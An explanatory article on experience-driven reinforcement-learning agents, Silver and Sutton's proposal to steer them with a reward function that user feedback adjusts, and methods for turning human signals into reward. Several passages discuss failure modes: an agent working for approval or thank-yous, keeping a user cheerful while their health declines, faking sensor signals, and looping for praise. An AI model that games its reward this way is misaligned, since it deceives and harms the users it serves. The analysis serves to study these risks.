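# Steering experience-driven reinforcement-learning agents with human feedback

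## Agents that learn from experience

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a score for the result, and changes to score higher next time. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players of Go and StarCraft II, and AI companies use the method to finish training chatbots that first learned from human text. Some leading researchers expect the most capable future systems to be experience-driven agents, which learn mostly from the results of their own actions over a long period and little or not at all from human writing.

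Someone would have to decide what an agent that learns from experience aims at. In April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that users could steer the agent with feedback, which would adjust its scoring rule as it learns. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and other critics argue that this would fail. Much of the disagreement is about how a score affects the program that learns from it.

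### How reinforcement learning works

The agent is the program that learns and acts, and its environment is everything it deals with, including people. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a single number as its reward. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is an assistant that looks after somebody's health. It might observe smartwatch readings and messages from the user, act by giving advice, and get a reward that a formula computes from the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens into a reward. Designers can write it in code or train a neural network to compute it. The agent's policy, which changes as it learns, is how likely it is to take each possible action in each situation.

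An agent that always grabbed the biggest immediate reward would never recommend exercise, which tires people today and helps them next month. So the training aims at the discounted return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. If γ is 0.9 and the third reward is 10, it counts as 0.81 × 10, or 8.1. The choice of γ matters a good deal for an agent meant to run for months, because a reward fifty steps after the next one keeps about half a percent of its weight when γ is 0.9 and about 95 percent when γ is 0.999.

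An agent cannot see its future rewards, so it learns a value function that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or plan. Reward and value are easy to confuse. A chess program may get its only reward when the game ends, but at move 20 it must already choose between positions. It chooses by comparing their estimated values, and later uses the reward to correct those estimates.

Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton described in 1988, makes that correction without waiting for the end of the game. After every step the agent compares its old estimate with a slightly better-informed one:

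V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated value of the agent's previous situation, V(s′) the estimated value of its new one, r the reward it received in between, and α (alpha) a step size that controls how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the health assistant values "user sleeps badly" at 5. It suggests an earlier bedtime, receives a reward of 1, and reaches "user sleeps somewhat better", which it values at 8. With γ at 0.9, this experience puts the value of the previous situation at 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so the estimate of 5 was too low by an error of 3.2. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of that error, to 5.32. In many designs, the error also makes the agent more likely to repeat the action in future.

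Most of that correction came from another estimate, the 8, and only a little from the reward. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards in this way from rewards to whatever tends to come before them, and the agent starts to favour situations that have never produced a reward directly.

Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action. They can use it to plan by simulating several courses of action and estimating the return from each before acting in the real world. Silver and Sutton imagine the health assistant choosing whether to recommend a local gym or a health podcast. Its world model would predict how each recommendation would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user would say next, so the agent would also be learning to predict the person who gives it feedback.

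Chatbots were trained differently, in two phases that Kahn (2026) describes in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. In pre-training, a large language model learns from a vast amount of text which words tend to follow which. In post-training, people rate the model's answers, sometimes with just a thumbs up or thumbs down, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated kinds of answers more frequent. Because nobody can rate millions of answers by hand, engineers usually train a second network to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Silver and Sutton complain that it "side-stepped the need for value functions" by replacing the agent's own long-range estimate with a human expert's judgment. That is a little unfair, since the usual implementations of RLHF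 did train a value function, although it estimated reward only up to the end of the answer.

### The era of experience

Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. Their essay is a chapter for *Designing an Intelligence*, which MIT Press had not yet published when Crouse reported on the essay in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (2025).

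Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into an "era of simulation", when agents mastered games with fixed rules and exact scores, and a later era of human data, when language models gained enormous breadth by imitating people. They think the shift to human data also cost agents the ability to discover things for themselves. In their view, most of the text that could still improve a strong model has been used or soon will be, and existing text doesn't contain proofs that nobody has found. They also write that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they give no measurement of the slowdown.

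AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, is a strong example of an agent that learns from experience. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs, and learned from the results. People wrote only about 0.1% of the proofs in its data.

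Silver and Sutton expect the next generation of agents to differ from chatbots in how long they operate, how they act, what rewards them and how they reason.

Chatbots mostly work in short episodes in which a user asks, the model answers, and little or nothing carries over to the next conversation. An experience-driven agent would keep adapting through one long stream of experience, as an animal does. A language tutor could follow a student for years. A science agent could spend as long trying to find a new material, and some of its steps might look useless or even harmful at the time but help much later.

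Such agents would also act directly on the world, rather than only exchanging text with a person as a chatbot does. They would run code, operate computers through the same interfaces people use, point telescopes, or move a robotic arm in a laboratory. The two authors acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent works on its own for a long time.

Language models reason by writing out steps that resemble human thought, but Silver and Sutton consider it very unlikely that human language is the best medium for reasoning. An agent that imitates human thought also picks up its mistakes. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these stages by running experiments, and an agent would have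 to do the same. The two researchers admit that people may find it harder to interpret an agent that has moved away from human ways of thinking.

### Human prejudgement and grounded reward

The remaining difference, in rewards, matters most for steering. Silver and Sutton say that chatbots learn from human prejudgement, meaning that a person rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. For example, a doctor rates a health assistant's advice as good or bad before any patient has followed it.

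They believe this limits what the agent can achieve. If a strategy works but looks wrong to the rater, it gets a low score, training makes it rarer, and nobody finds out that it worked. The standard example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Every expert commenting on the match thought the move was a mistake, but it later turned out to be a key to AlphaGo's win. Kahn points out that human raters might well have given it a thumbs down.

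Silver and Sutton call the ceiling that human judgement places on an agent's performance "impenetrable". The word fits a case like move 37 but is too strong for many others. People can often recognise a good result that they could not have produced themselves, such as a joke or a short proof, and on these tasks their ratings can train an agent to perform well above their own level. The height of the ceiling depends on how well the rater can judge results, which varies a lot between tasks. It may be quite low for a plan whose effects take a year to appear.

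"Welcome to the Era of Experience" instead proposes grounded rewards, which a reward function computes from measured consequences. The health assistant's reward would come from heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor's from the student's exam results, and that of an agent meant to slow global warming from carbon dioxide levels. The paper's long list of possible signals mixes crop yields and error rates with profit, "likes" and power.

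People can supply grounded rewards too. If a user eats a cake and reports that it was tasty, the report is grounded because it measures a consequence of the agent's recipe. Reports of how bad a headache is or how tired someone feels after exercise are grounded for the same reason. An expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is prejudging it. Silver and Sutton remark that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience.

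Human feedback is grounded when people judge an answer after experiencing its effects. A thumbs up on a chatbot's bedtime story meets this test, because the effect that matters is the reader's pleasure, which the rating measures. The same click on mortgage advice is a guess about how the advice will turn out over the next thirty years. Even a grounded reward can be a poor measure of what someone wanted. For example, a student who crams for an exam can earn a high score without gaining the lasting knowledge the exam was meant to encourage.

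Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal, and that the user's feedback keeps adjusting. Designers could in principle build a separate agent for each of the many available signals. Silver and Sutton had earlier argued, with two colleagues, that maximising even one simple reward in a rich enough world might produce broad intelligence, because many skills would help to maximise it. But an agent that maximises step counts would not help a user who wants to learn Spanish.

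### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men have since started companies. Silver's is Ineffable Intelligence, in London. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (Cooley, 2026), a notice from the law firm that advised the company, describes this as Europe's largest seed round. The British government also invested through its fund Sovereign AI (2026), alongside the state-owned British Business Bank, and the fund offers the company time on public supercomputers. In June the company arranged to rent Google Cloud's Vera Rubin chips (Adshead, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, 2026).

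By September, Silver had brought six "cofounders" into Ineffable Intelligence, four of them former DeepMind colleagues, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Junhyuk Oh, who runs reinforcement learning at the company, led the reinforcement-learning work on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, and later used AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms. Wojciech Czarnecki, who oversees the science team, studied how groups of agents learn to cooperate and compete.

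Silver's plan goes further than the 2025 essay, which described building on the foundations of existing AI, and further than AlphaProof, which started from human proofs. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the company's investors Huang and Lin, describes a planned "superlearner" with no pre-training and no human data. This matters for steering because a language model already has some sense of what people mean by "fitness" or "that hurt", while an agent with a blank start would have to learn what a complaint means from what happens after it receives one.

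Sutton's company is smaller, and his complaint about the field is different. He and Khurram Javed, a former student, left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab in Toronto. Sutton wrote in the announcement that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The two want to build an agent with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. The algorithms learn from each moment as it comes, without storing or replaying data (BetaKit, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). In November, Javed announced a first funding round of undisclosed size (Cole, 2026, *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*).

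Oak Lab builds on what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, so the agent's knowledge is a rough approximation that it has to keep revising for the part of the world it is in. *The Oak Architecture*, a design Sutton presented in 2025, follows from this hypothesis. Every component keeps learning for as long as the agent runs, and each weight has its own step size (the α of the temporal-difference rule), which the system tunes as it runs.

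### Language models that learn by trial and error

These projects differ less from ordinary language models than their founders suggest. Developers already train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that a computer can run or solving a problem whose answer can be compared with a known solution. Silver and Sutton's definition counts those rewards as grounded, and the two cite such work, including that of the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that the transition may have begun.

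These models mostly lack a long stream of experience. They learn in training and stop learning when the developer releases them. "Their weights never change," Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview with two of Oak Lab's investors. Javed allows for a couple of exceptions at Cursor, a maker of programming tools, which updates some of its models from users' behaviour. But he objects that such an update pools the behaviour of thousands of people, when he wants to teach his own copy something specific.

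The interviewers objected that a model can hold general skills in its weights and pick up the rest from its context, the text available to it while it works. Sutton argues that this is not enough, because forming new concepts requires changes to the weights. Yet a footnote in his essay with Silver defines a reinforcement-learning algorithm as one that adapts from experience "by any means", and gives adaptation in context as an example. By that definition, a language-model agent that tries a fix, reads the error message and tries something else is already learning from experience, though it keeps what it learned only until its context is cleared.

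The dispute over whether experience-driven agents will displace language models therefore remains open. In June 2026 Sutton argued that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own outputs, and so cannot make real discoveries (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). The argument works against pure imitation, but it is much weaker against a language model whose work goes to a proof checker, because the checker evaluates the outputs. The large AI companies are betting on that combination and keep adding reinforcement learning to models that were first trained on human text.

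Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the great successes of learning from experience alone came in closed problems with precisely defined rewards, and that those agents never moved on to open-ended ones. Even the founders differ on how much human data to give up. Silver wants to use no human data, while Javed told his interviewers that developers can do as much pre-training as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards.

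## A reward function that user feedback adjusts

Silver and Sutton's proposal for steering an agent takes up two paragraphs and a footnote. A neural network would compute the agent's reward from measured signals and would be retrained using users' reactions to what the agent does.

Engineers already do something like this by hand. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how OpenAI rewarded its agents for the video game Dota 2. Experts on the game picked a set of signals from it and weighted each by how much they thought it mattered. An agent rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly. Sony's engineers rewarded their Gran Turismo agent for its progress around the track, but it would stay behind a fast opponent instead of risking a collision to overtake, so they added a reward for passing other cars. In this kind of work, people repeatedly watch the agent, decide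 what is wrong, edit the reward function and train again. Silver and Sutton want to automate the editing and let the user decide what is wrong.

### The two levels

The inner level is ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward network takes the agent's exchanges with the user and measurements of the world as input, and outputs a single number, the reward. The user's request, such as "improve my fitness" or help with learning Spanish, determines which measurements count. The agent learns to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards.

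At the outer level, the user sometimes reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the reward network so that the agent's behaviour will satisfy them more. The agent keeps learning under the new reward function, and the user reacts to its new behaviour. Silver and Sutton hope a little human data can direct a lot of learning this way, since nobody has to rate individual steps. They also expect the loop to correct a badly chosen reward before it does much harm.

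As a formula, the two-level scheme looks like this:

maximise F(π_η) over η, where π_η is the policy that maximises E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

η (eta) stands for the parameters of the reward network, which computes every r, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. F is the user's feedback on the agent's behaviour. The user sees this behaviour but not the reward function, so the outer level has to determine how changing the reward would change the behaviour.

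### A fitness assistant changes its plan

Suppose the health assistant scores heart health, sleep and steps from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Its reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights of 0.2 for heart health, 0.2 for sleep and 0.6 for steps. It is choosing between plan A, with long runs late in the evening, and plan B, with shorter walks and an earlier bedtime.

| | Heart | Sleep | Steps | Reward with first weights | Reward with new weights |
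|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Plan B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Plan A earns 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.70 and plan B earns 0.58, so the assistant recommends the runs. After a week the user reports being exhausted and unhappy with the plan. In response, the outer level changes the weights to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Plan A now earns 0.48 and plan B 0.68, so the assistant switches to the walks without anyone having told it to or rated plan B.

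The agent can switch faster if it plans with a world model, because it can rescore both plans as soon as the weights change. If it relies on its value function, it needs new experience to correct the estimates it learned under the old weights.

More than one set of weights would fit the user's complaint. Weights of 0.8 for heart, 0.1 for sleep and 0.1 for steps would also put plan B ahead, by 0.61 to 0.52. Suppose the assistant then discovers plan C, a course of hard interval training that scores 0.9 for heart, 0.3 for sleep and 0.5 for steps. With the weights in the table, plan C earns 0.52 and ranks below plan B. With the heart-heavy weights, it earns 0.80 and ranks first, so a user who complained of exhaustion gets another plan with equally bad sleep. The user's words could prevent this if the reward network can connect "I'm sleeping badly" with the sleep signal. The example also assumes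 that all three signals are accurate, whereas Steven Byrnes argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that an agent could fake some of them.

### How feedback reaches the reward network

With three weights, the outer level could try different settings and keep the best. To adjust a network with millions of parameters, it needs a direction in which to move each one. The gradient provides this by giving the rate at which feedback would rise if that parameter increased slightly.

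An agent that always picks the higher-scoring plan gives the outer level no gradient to follow. If the sleep weight rises from 0.20 to 0.21, plan A still wins, so the behaviour and the feedback stay the same. Researchers usually solve this by having the agent choose partly at random, with higher-scoring plans more likely. For instance, the probability of each plan might be proportional to e^(10 × reward). With the first weights, the assistant then picks plan B about 23.1 percent of the time, and raising the sleep weight to 0.21 increases that to 24.0 percent. If the user dislikes plan A, this shift improves the average feedback, so the gradient raises the sleep weight. It also raises the heart weight, but only a fifth as much, because plan B beats plan A by 0.1 on heart and by 0.5 on sleep, and it lowers the steps weight.

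In an agent that learns, the reward affects behaviour only by way of the learning. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, showed how to trace a gradient through that process with the chain rule of calculus:

dF/dη = dF/dθ′ × dθ′/dη

θ′ (theta prime) stands for the policy's parameters after its next update. The factor dF/dθ′ measures how a change in the policy would change the true score, and reinforcement learning has had standard ways of estimating it for decades. The factor dθ′/dη measures how a change in the reward network would have changed the policy's update. It is computable because the update is itself a formula with the rewards in it.

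A higher learned reward at some moment makes the actions leading up to it more frequent. If those actions tend to lead to a good true score, the method raises the learned reward at that moment; otherwise, it lowers the reward. The method doesn't require a mathematical model of the user, because it uses the true score only as a number. It updates both the policy and the reward network after every stretch of play. To save data, it uses the same stretch for both updates and corrects for the change in the policy between them.

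The method's gradient accounts for only one update of the agent, so it misses most of the benefit of a reward change that takes a month of learning to show its full effect. The formula for the two-level scheme has the opposite problem, because it assumes that the agent has already found the best policy for its current reward, which an agent that never stops learning never does. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) deals with this by computing the gradient at whatever policy the inner learner returns. It also lets designers set limits on the inner level that hold under any reward. For example, a health assistant could have to preserve a minimum amount of sleep, however heavily the reward weighted steps.

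### Two readings of the proposal

Silver and Sutton describe the loop differently in their main text and in their fourth footnote. In the main text, the agent's reward is based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's satisfaction is feedback that helps select which of these signals to reward. In the footnote, human feedback is the single true reward and forms "the agent's overall objective". The agent earns this reward by building an intrinsic reward function, meaning one that generates rewards for the agent as a means to another goal.

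The two readings use the same formula but differ on what counts as a failure. Suppose plan A greatly improves the user's heart health, but the user complains about it. On the main text's reading, the complaints are a reason to check the weights, and a designer could build the system to discount them after a bad day or balance them against a doctor's report. On the footnote's reading, the plan has failed to the extent that the user complains. An assistant that kept the user cheerful while their health declined would be a complete success by the footnote's standard.

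In practice the distinction between the two would be less clear. The reward network takes in the conversation with the user as well as the sensor readings, so it could learn to reward a thank-you too. The agent would then be working directly for the user's approval, even in a system built on the main text's interpretation.

### The optimal reward problem

The footnote cites a 2004 paper on intrinsic rewards by Nuttapong Chentanez, Andrew Barto and Satinder Singh. Barto shared the Turing Award with Sutton. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) later made the idea of intrinsic rewards precise, using evolution as the model. Evolution favours animals that leave many descendants, but what animals feel is hunger, pain and curiosity. The 2009 paper defines the optimal reward function for a given agent as the one that leads it to the highest average fitness across a range of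 environments, where fitness is a score for the agent's whole life.

The researchers tested the definition on a simulated creature that lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but the creature could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and many produced fitter creatures than any that rewarded only the absence of hunger. The best one penalised thirst. A hungry creature lost 0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and 0.01 if it was not. The size of the penalty mattered a lot. Some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the creature drank far more often and ate too little.

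In another experiment the food was inside boxes, and in one version it appeared only in the second half of the creature's life. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions gave the creature a reward for opening boxes. The creature spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and could feed itself as soon as food appeared.

So the reward function that best serves a goal may look quite unlike the goal, which makes the footnote's version of the scheme hard to inspect. A user who found a large reward for afternoon phone calls in the health assistant, for example, could not tell whether it was a mistake or an indirect way to improve sleep.

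A personal assistant has only one lifetime, so it can't spend one testing each of thousands of reward functions. A year later, Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, found a way to improve the reward function while the agent is running. Their agent planned a fixed number of steps ahead and chose its actions partly at random, as in the fitness example. To improve the reward function, it followed a gradient from the designer's score back through the planning to the reward. The researchers proved that under certain conditions the method settles, typically on a reward function that no small change would improve, though a very different one might still be better.

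Their test used a simulated bird that hunted worms at the ends of three corridors. A worm was never more than six steps away, so birds that could plan six steps ahead gained nothing from changing the reward. Birds with shorter planning ranges gained a great deal and, with a flexible enough reward function, came close to the best possible score, because the reward could draw them towards worms beyond that range. The researchers also gave some birds a faulty map that left out the walls between the corridors. Adjusting the reward also made up for this error, although learning took more than ten times as long.

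A learned reward of this kind compensates for the limits of a particular agent. If the agent becomes better at planning, the same reward may distract it. In the bird experiment this would cause little trouble, because the designers could go back to counting worms. A user who wants to be healthier has no such exact score, so the outer level would have to keep adjusting the reward as the agent improves.

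### Learned rewards in deep reinforcement learning

Zheng and colleagues applied the method to neural networks that learn to act from experience. In their main experiments, the agent maximised the game's score plus a learned reward, while the outer level adjusted the learned reward to raise the game's score alone. The agent did better with the learned reward than without it on all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than ten percent on nine of them, with 50 million steps of play in each run. This comparison probably overstates the gain a little, because the researchers tuned the new method's settings for each game but left the comparison agent on its defaults.

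They did no such tuning for five simulated robots, which received their true reward all at once every 20 steps. The learned reward improved the performance of four robots but worsened that of the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant.

A further test with the robots comes closest to what Silver and Sutton propose. The policy trained only on the learned reward, and the true reward affected it only through the outer level. This worked about as well as using both rewards on three of the five robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. An agent can therefore learn complicated behaviour from a reward function that another process is tuning at the same time. But the outer level received at least 50,000 readings of the true reward, at least one every 20 steps for a million steps. A user who rated the health assistant once a day would supply 365 ratings in a year.

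A meta-gradient is a gradient that passes through another learner's updates, and it can adjust more than rewards. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) used one to discover an entire learning rule, to replace hand-written ones such as temporal-difference learning. The rule was a neural network that began with random settings. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learned by the network's current rule, and the meta-gradient shifted the network towards rules that led to higher scores. The system could run hundreds of agents in parallel.

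A rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked well on two collections of games not used to discover it. The researchers then added those collections to the training set, discovered a second rule, and tested both rules on three more games, including the dungeon game NetHack. The discovered rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several hard benchmarks, and they improved as the training environments grew in number and variety.

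Silver and Junhyuk Oh, now colleagues at Ineffable Intelligence, both worked on that project, and Oh also worked on the 2018 study. The company therefore has people who know how to build an outer level, though that doesn't mean they will build one that uses feedback from users.

In all these experiments, from the thirsty creature to the discovered learning rules, the researchers already had the score they cared about. The outer level could measure it easily, without error, and as often as needed. The results are good evidence that an outer level can raise a known score, but they provide very little evidence about whether it can find out what a person wants.

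### Preferences in place of a score

*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) puts preferences on the outer level. An agent trains on a learned reward, and the outer level uses pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour to adjust the reward network so that the preferred clip in each pair receives the larger total reward. Each run used 500 comparisons, far fewer than the readings in the robot experiments. However, a program made the comparisons by checking which clip had the higher true score, so the simulated person was perfectly consistent. New comparisons arrived every 20,000 steps, which would take more than two years for a health assistant that acted once an hour.

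Zheng's outer level changes the reward to raise the score, whereas the outer level in this experiment learns from comparisons and is trained to predict them. It can predict them perfectly even if the user dislikes everything the agent does. When the gradient also passes through the policy, the reward network influences which behaviour the user gets to compare. Training can then improve the predictions by steering the agent towards behaviour whose ratings are easy to predict, whether or not the user likes it.

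*Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a mathematical study of how much data such methods need, assumes that the probabilities of different feedback on the same behaviour don't depend on the current reward function or policy. This allows for a user whose mood varies, but not for one whose standards shift over months of using the assistant. For example, someone who has become fit may find last spring's plan far too easy.

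Work on chatbots uses the language of two levels more loosely. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a small network, trained on 64 auxiliary tasks, to the usual RLHF reward model. With the extra network, an eight-billion-parameter language model won 90.8 percent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The best rival training method reached 86.9 percent. The gain on a mathematics test was larger, from 47.8 to 53.4 percent.

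Chu describes this as a two-level problem, but the extra network learns from pairs of better and worse answers and then stays frozen while the chatbot trains. No gradient passes through the chatbot's learning, and users can't change the reward during training. The design also keeps the extra reward close to a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged and only makes it easier to learn. Steering has to change which policy is best, as the new weights in the fitness example did when they changed which plan was best.

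One of Chu's side experiments bears on a reward function that keeps changing. The extra network normally processes the chatbot's answers through a frozen copy of the original model. When Chu replaced the frozen copy with the chatbot being trained, the extra reward fluctuated far more and the win rate fell to 87.1 percent. This is one result on one model, but it suggests that an agent learns less well when its reward drifts during training.

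### What the proposal leaves open

Silver and Sutton present their scheme as a sketch and acknowledge that other approaches may work. They do not explain which observations should become rewards or which signal should take priority when two conflict, a gap that the blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) criticizes. They also say little about the feedback, and their only example of it is the user's "satisfaction level".

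It matters whose satisfaction that is, because an employer or an insurer might pay for the health assistant and want something different from what the person wearing the watch wants. Mathewson thinks it is important to ask who designs a reward function and who is affected by the agent that learns from it, especially if they are different people. A company also has to decide how far to pool feedback from different users. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the reward function captured what all the environments had in common, such as the need for water, and each creature learned where to find water in its own environment. A reward network trained on feedback from a million users would likewise learn what most of them want, and one person's complaint would barely change it. A separate network for each user would respond to the complaint but would have very little data. The obvious compromise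 is to train a shared network and then fine-tune a copy for each user. Silver and Sutton mention fine-tuning but don't say what the starting point would be.

The outer level also needs its own time horizon. Suppose the user rates plan A at 2 out of 10 each week for the first four weeks, while the running hurts, and at 9 for the next eight. The user rates plan B at 6 every week. Plan B has a much higher average after four weeks, but over all twelve weeks plan A averages 6.7. An outer level that updates every week would drop plan A before the user began to enjoy it, but waiting three months between updates would leave users on bad plans for that long. The discount factor γ doesn't solve this problem because it only affects how the agent weighs future rewards, not how the outer level weighs future feedback.

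User feedback could also bring human prejudgement back in through the reward function. Users may react to a plan when they first read it, before they have tried it. If those reactions retrain the reward network, the system will learn to avoid plans that look bad, much as a human rater might have trained AlphaGo not to play move 37. The footnote specifies "grounded" human feedback, which would exclude such reactions, but the main text mentions only feedback. To keep to the footnote's standard, the assistant would have to ignore objections that users raise before trying a plan, including some with good reasons behind them, such as a bad knee.

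## Turning human signals into reward

People give feedback in many forms. The user of a health assistant might choose between two plans, rate a workout, move a run to the afternoon, complain about a bad knee and sigh at a reminder. Turning each of these into a number for the reward network requires an assumption about why the person did it.

### Feedback as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every human signal as a choice from a set of options, though the person often doesn't think of it as a choice. To interpret a signal, a designer has to specify the options and the agent behaviour that each one stands for. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running. Leaving it on stands for the rest of the robot's plan, and switching it off stands for staying still from that moment. The robot can infer that the person thought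 staying still was better than continuing the plan.

The model assumes that people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes, mostly when the options are close:

P(c) = e^(β × r(c)) / (the sum of e^(β × r) over all the options)

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0 they choose at random, and if it is very high they almost never make a mistake.

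With two options, this becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is the usual way to train the reward model in RLHF. If β is 1, the probability that someone prefers A to B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted chance that a person prefers the option with the higher reward is 73 percent when the reward gap is 1 and 88 percent when it is 2. If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward network until its predicted probabilities match the choices people made.

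Some questions are much more informative than others. In the fitness example, two sets of weights fitted the user's complaint about late runs, one stressing sleep and the other heart health. Suppose the assistant considers them equally likely and β is 10. If it asks the user to compare the late runs with the walks, both sets predict that the user will prefer the walks, and that answer raises the probability of the sleep-heavy weights only from 50 to 55 percent. If it instead asks the user to compare the walks with the hard interval training, the two sets predict opposite answers, and if the user chooses the walks, the probability rises from 50 to 86 percent.

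Jeon and colleagues suggest that an agent could pick its questions this way, and also which kind of feedback to ask for. In their experiments, demonstrations taught the agent most at the start, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. Different kinds of signal can go into one calculation, but each needs its own β, which determines, for example, how much a correction counts relative to a rating. If a designer sets these values wrongly, the agent may give the most weight to the least reliable signal.

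### What each kind of signal reveals

A comparison shows which of two behaviours a person prefers. It is fairly easy to interpret when the person has seen both, but the user of a health assistant follows only one plan at a time. When they choose between last month's plan and a new one, they are comparing a plan they have experienced with a guess about one they haven't, so their answer is partly human prejudgement.

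A person can rate a single experience on its own. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, study an agent that receives a score on a fixed scale after each attempt at a task. They assume that known features of the whole attempt determine how likely each score is, and the agent maximises its expected score. This treats a rise from 2 to 3 as equal to a rise from 8 to 9, which people may not intend. Under these assumptions, the agent's total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so its average shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero. The proof also assumes that the agent already knows how its actions affect the world, and all the tests used simulated grids.

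A correction shows that a nearby alternative would be better than what the agent is doing. When someone pushes a robot's arm to one side, the designer has to guess how much of the movement the person wanted to change. One method bends the rest of the arm's path smoothly to fit the push, and treats the result as better than the paths that other pushes would have produced. Similarly, a user who moves a morning run from six to seven might mean that day or every day.

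People can also state a goal in words. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving. It can avoid this mistake by considering what else the person might have said, since someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have asked for that. Experts sometimes state a goal as a reward formula instead. Jeon and colleagues recommend treating the formula as evidence of what the expert wants in the situations they had in mind when writing it, and as much weaker evidence about other situations.

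Even in familiar situations, reward formulas can be badly wrong. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes checking nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven gave a higher total reward to a drive that crashed halfway than to leaving the car parked.

A report such as "my knee hurts" describes how a consequence felt to the person, which a heart-rate sensor can't measure. Designers have to assume that people notice how they feel, describe it honestly and use words fairly consistently from week to week. The cause of the feeling may also be unclear. A headache after a run could come from the run, the heat or last night's wine, so the reward network might need many reports to learn which plans to avoid.

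### Praise as reward or advice

An agent has to interpret even a thumbs up, which is nearly a number already. It has to treat praise quite differently depending on whether the praise is a reward to collect or advice about what to do.

Suppose a trainer gives a virtual dog 1 point for each step towards a goal and 0 for any other step, meaning only that each rewarded step was a good one. A dog five steps away can earn 5 points by walking to the goal, which ends the task, but it can earn more by stepping back and forth forever. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle, and it has often appeared when agents treated human feedback as reward.

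TAMER, which Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, avoids most such cycles. It learns to predict how much praise each action would get and picks the one with the highest predicted praise, without adding up future praise. It assumes that the trainer has already taken the future into account, and that the same action in the same situation always deserves the same praise.

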